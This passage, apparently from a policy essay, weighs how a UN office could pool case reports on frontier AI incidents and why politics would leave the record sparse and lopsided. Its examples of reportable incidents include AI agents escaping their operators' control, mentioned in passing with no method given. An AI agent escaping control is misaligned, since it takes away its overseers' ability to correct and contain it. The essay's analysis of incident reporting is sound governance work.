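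Politics would leave the system nearly empty of case reports on frontier AI. Without reports from the United States, a UN office would have almost no inside accounts of how American agents escaped, and China's record on Covid-19 suggests that it wouldn't be eager to supply its own. Alerts would be patchy, but countries under attack would have good reason to send them. If members behaved as they do under the Biological Weapons Convention, about 60% would contribute something to a pooled record each year, though much of it would have little detail.

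Such a record would be lopsided, and a member that honestly reported its AI agents' escapes could look worse than the United States if the United States did not take part. The office would have to list the non-reporting countries beside every total.
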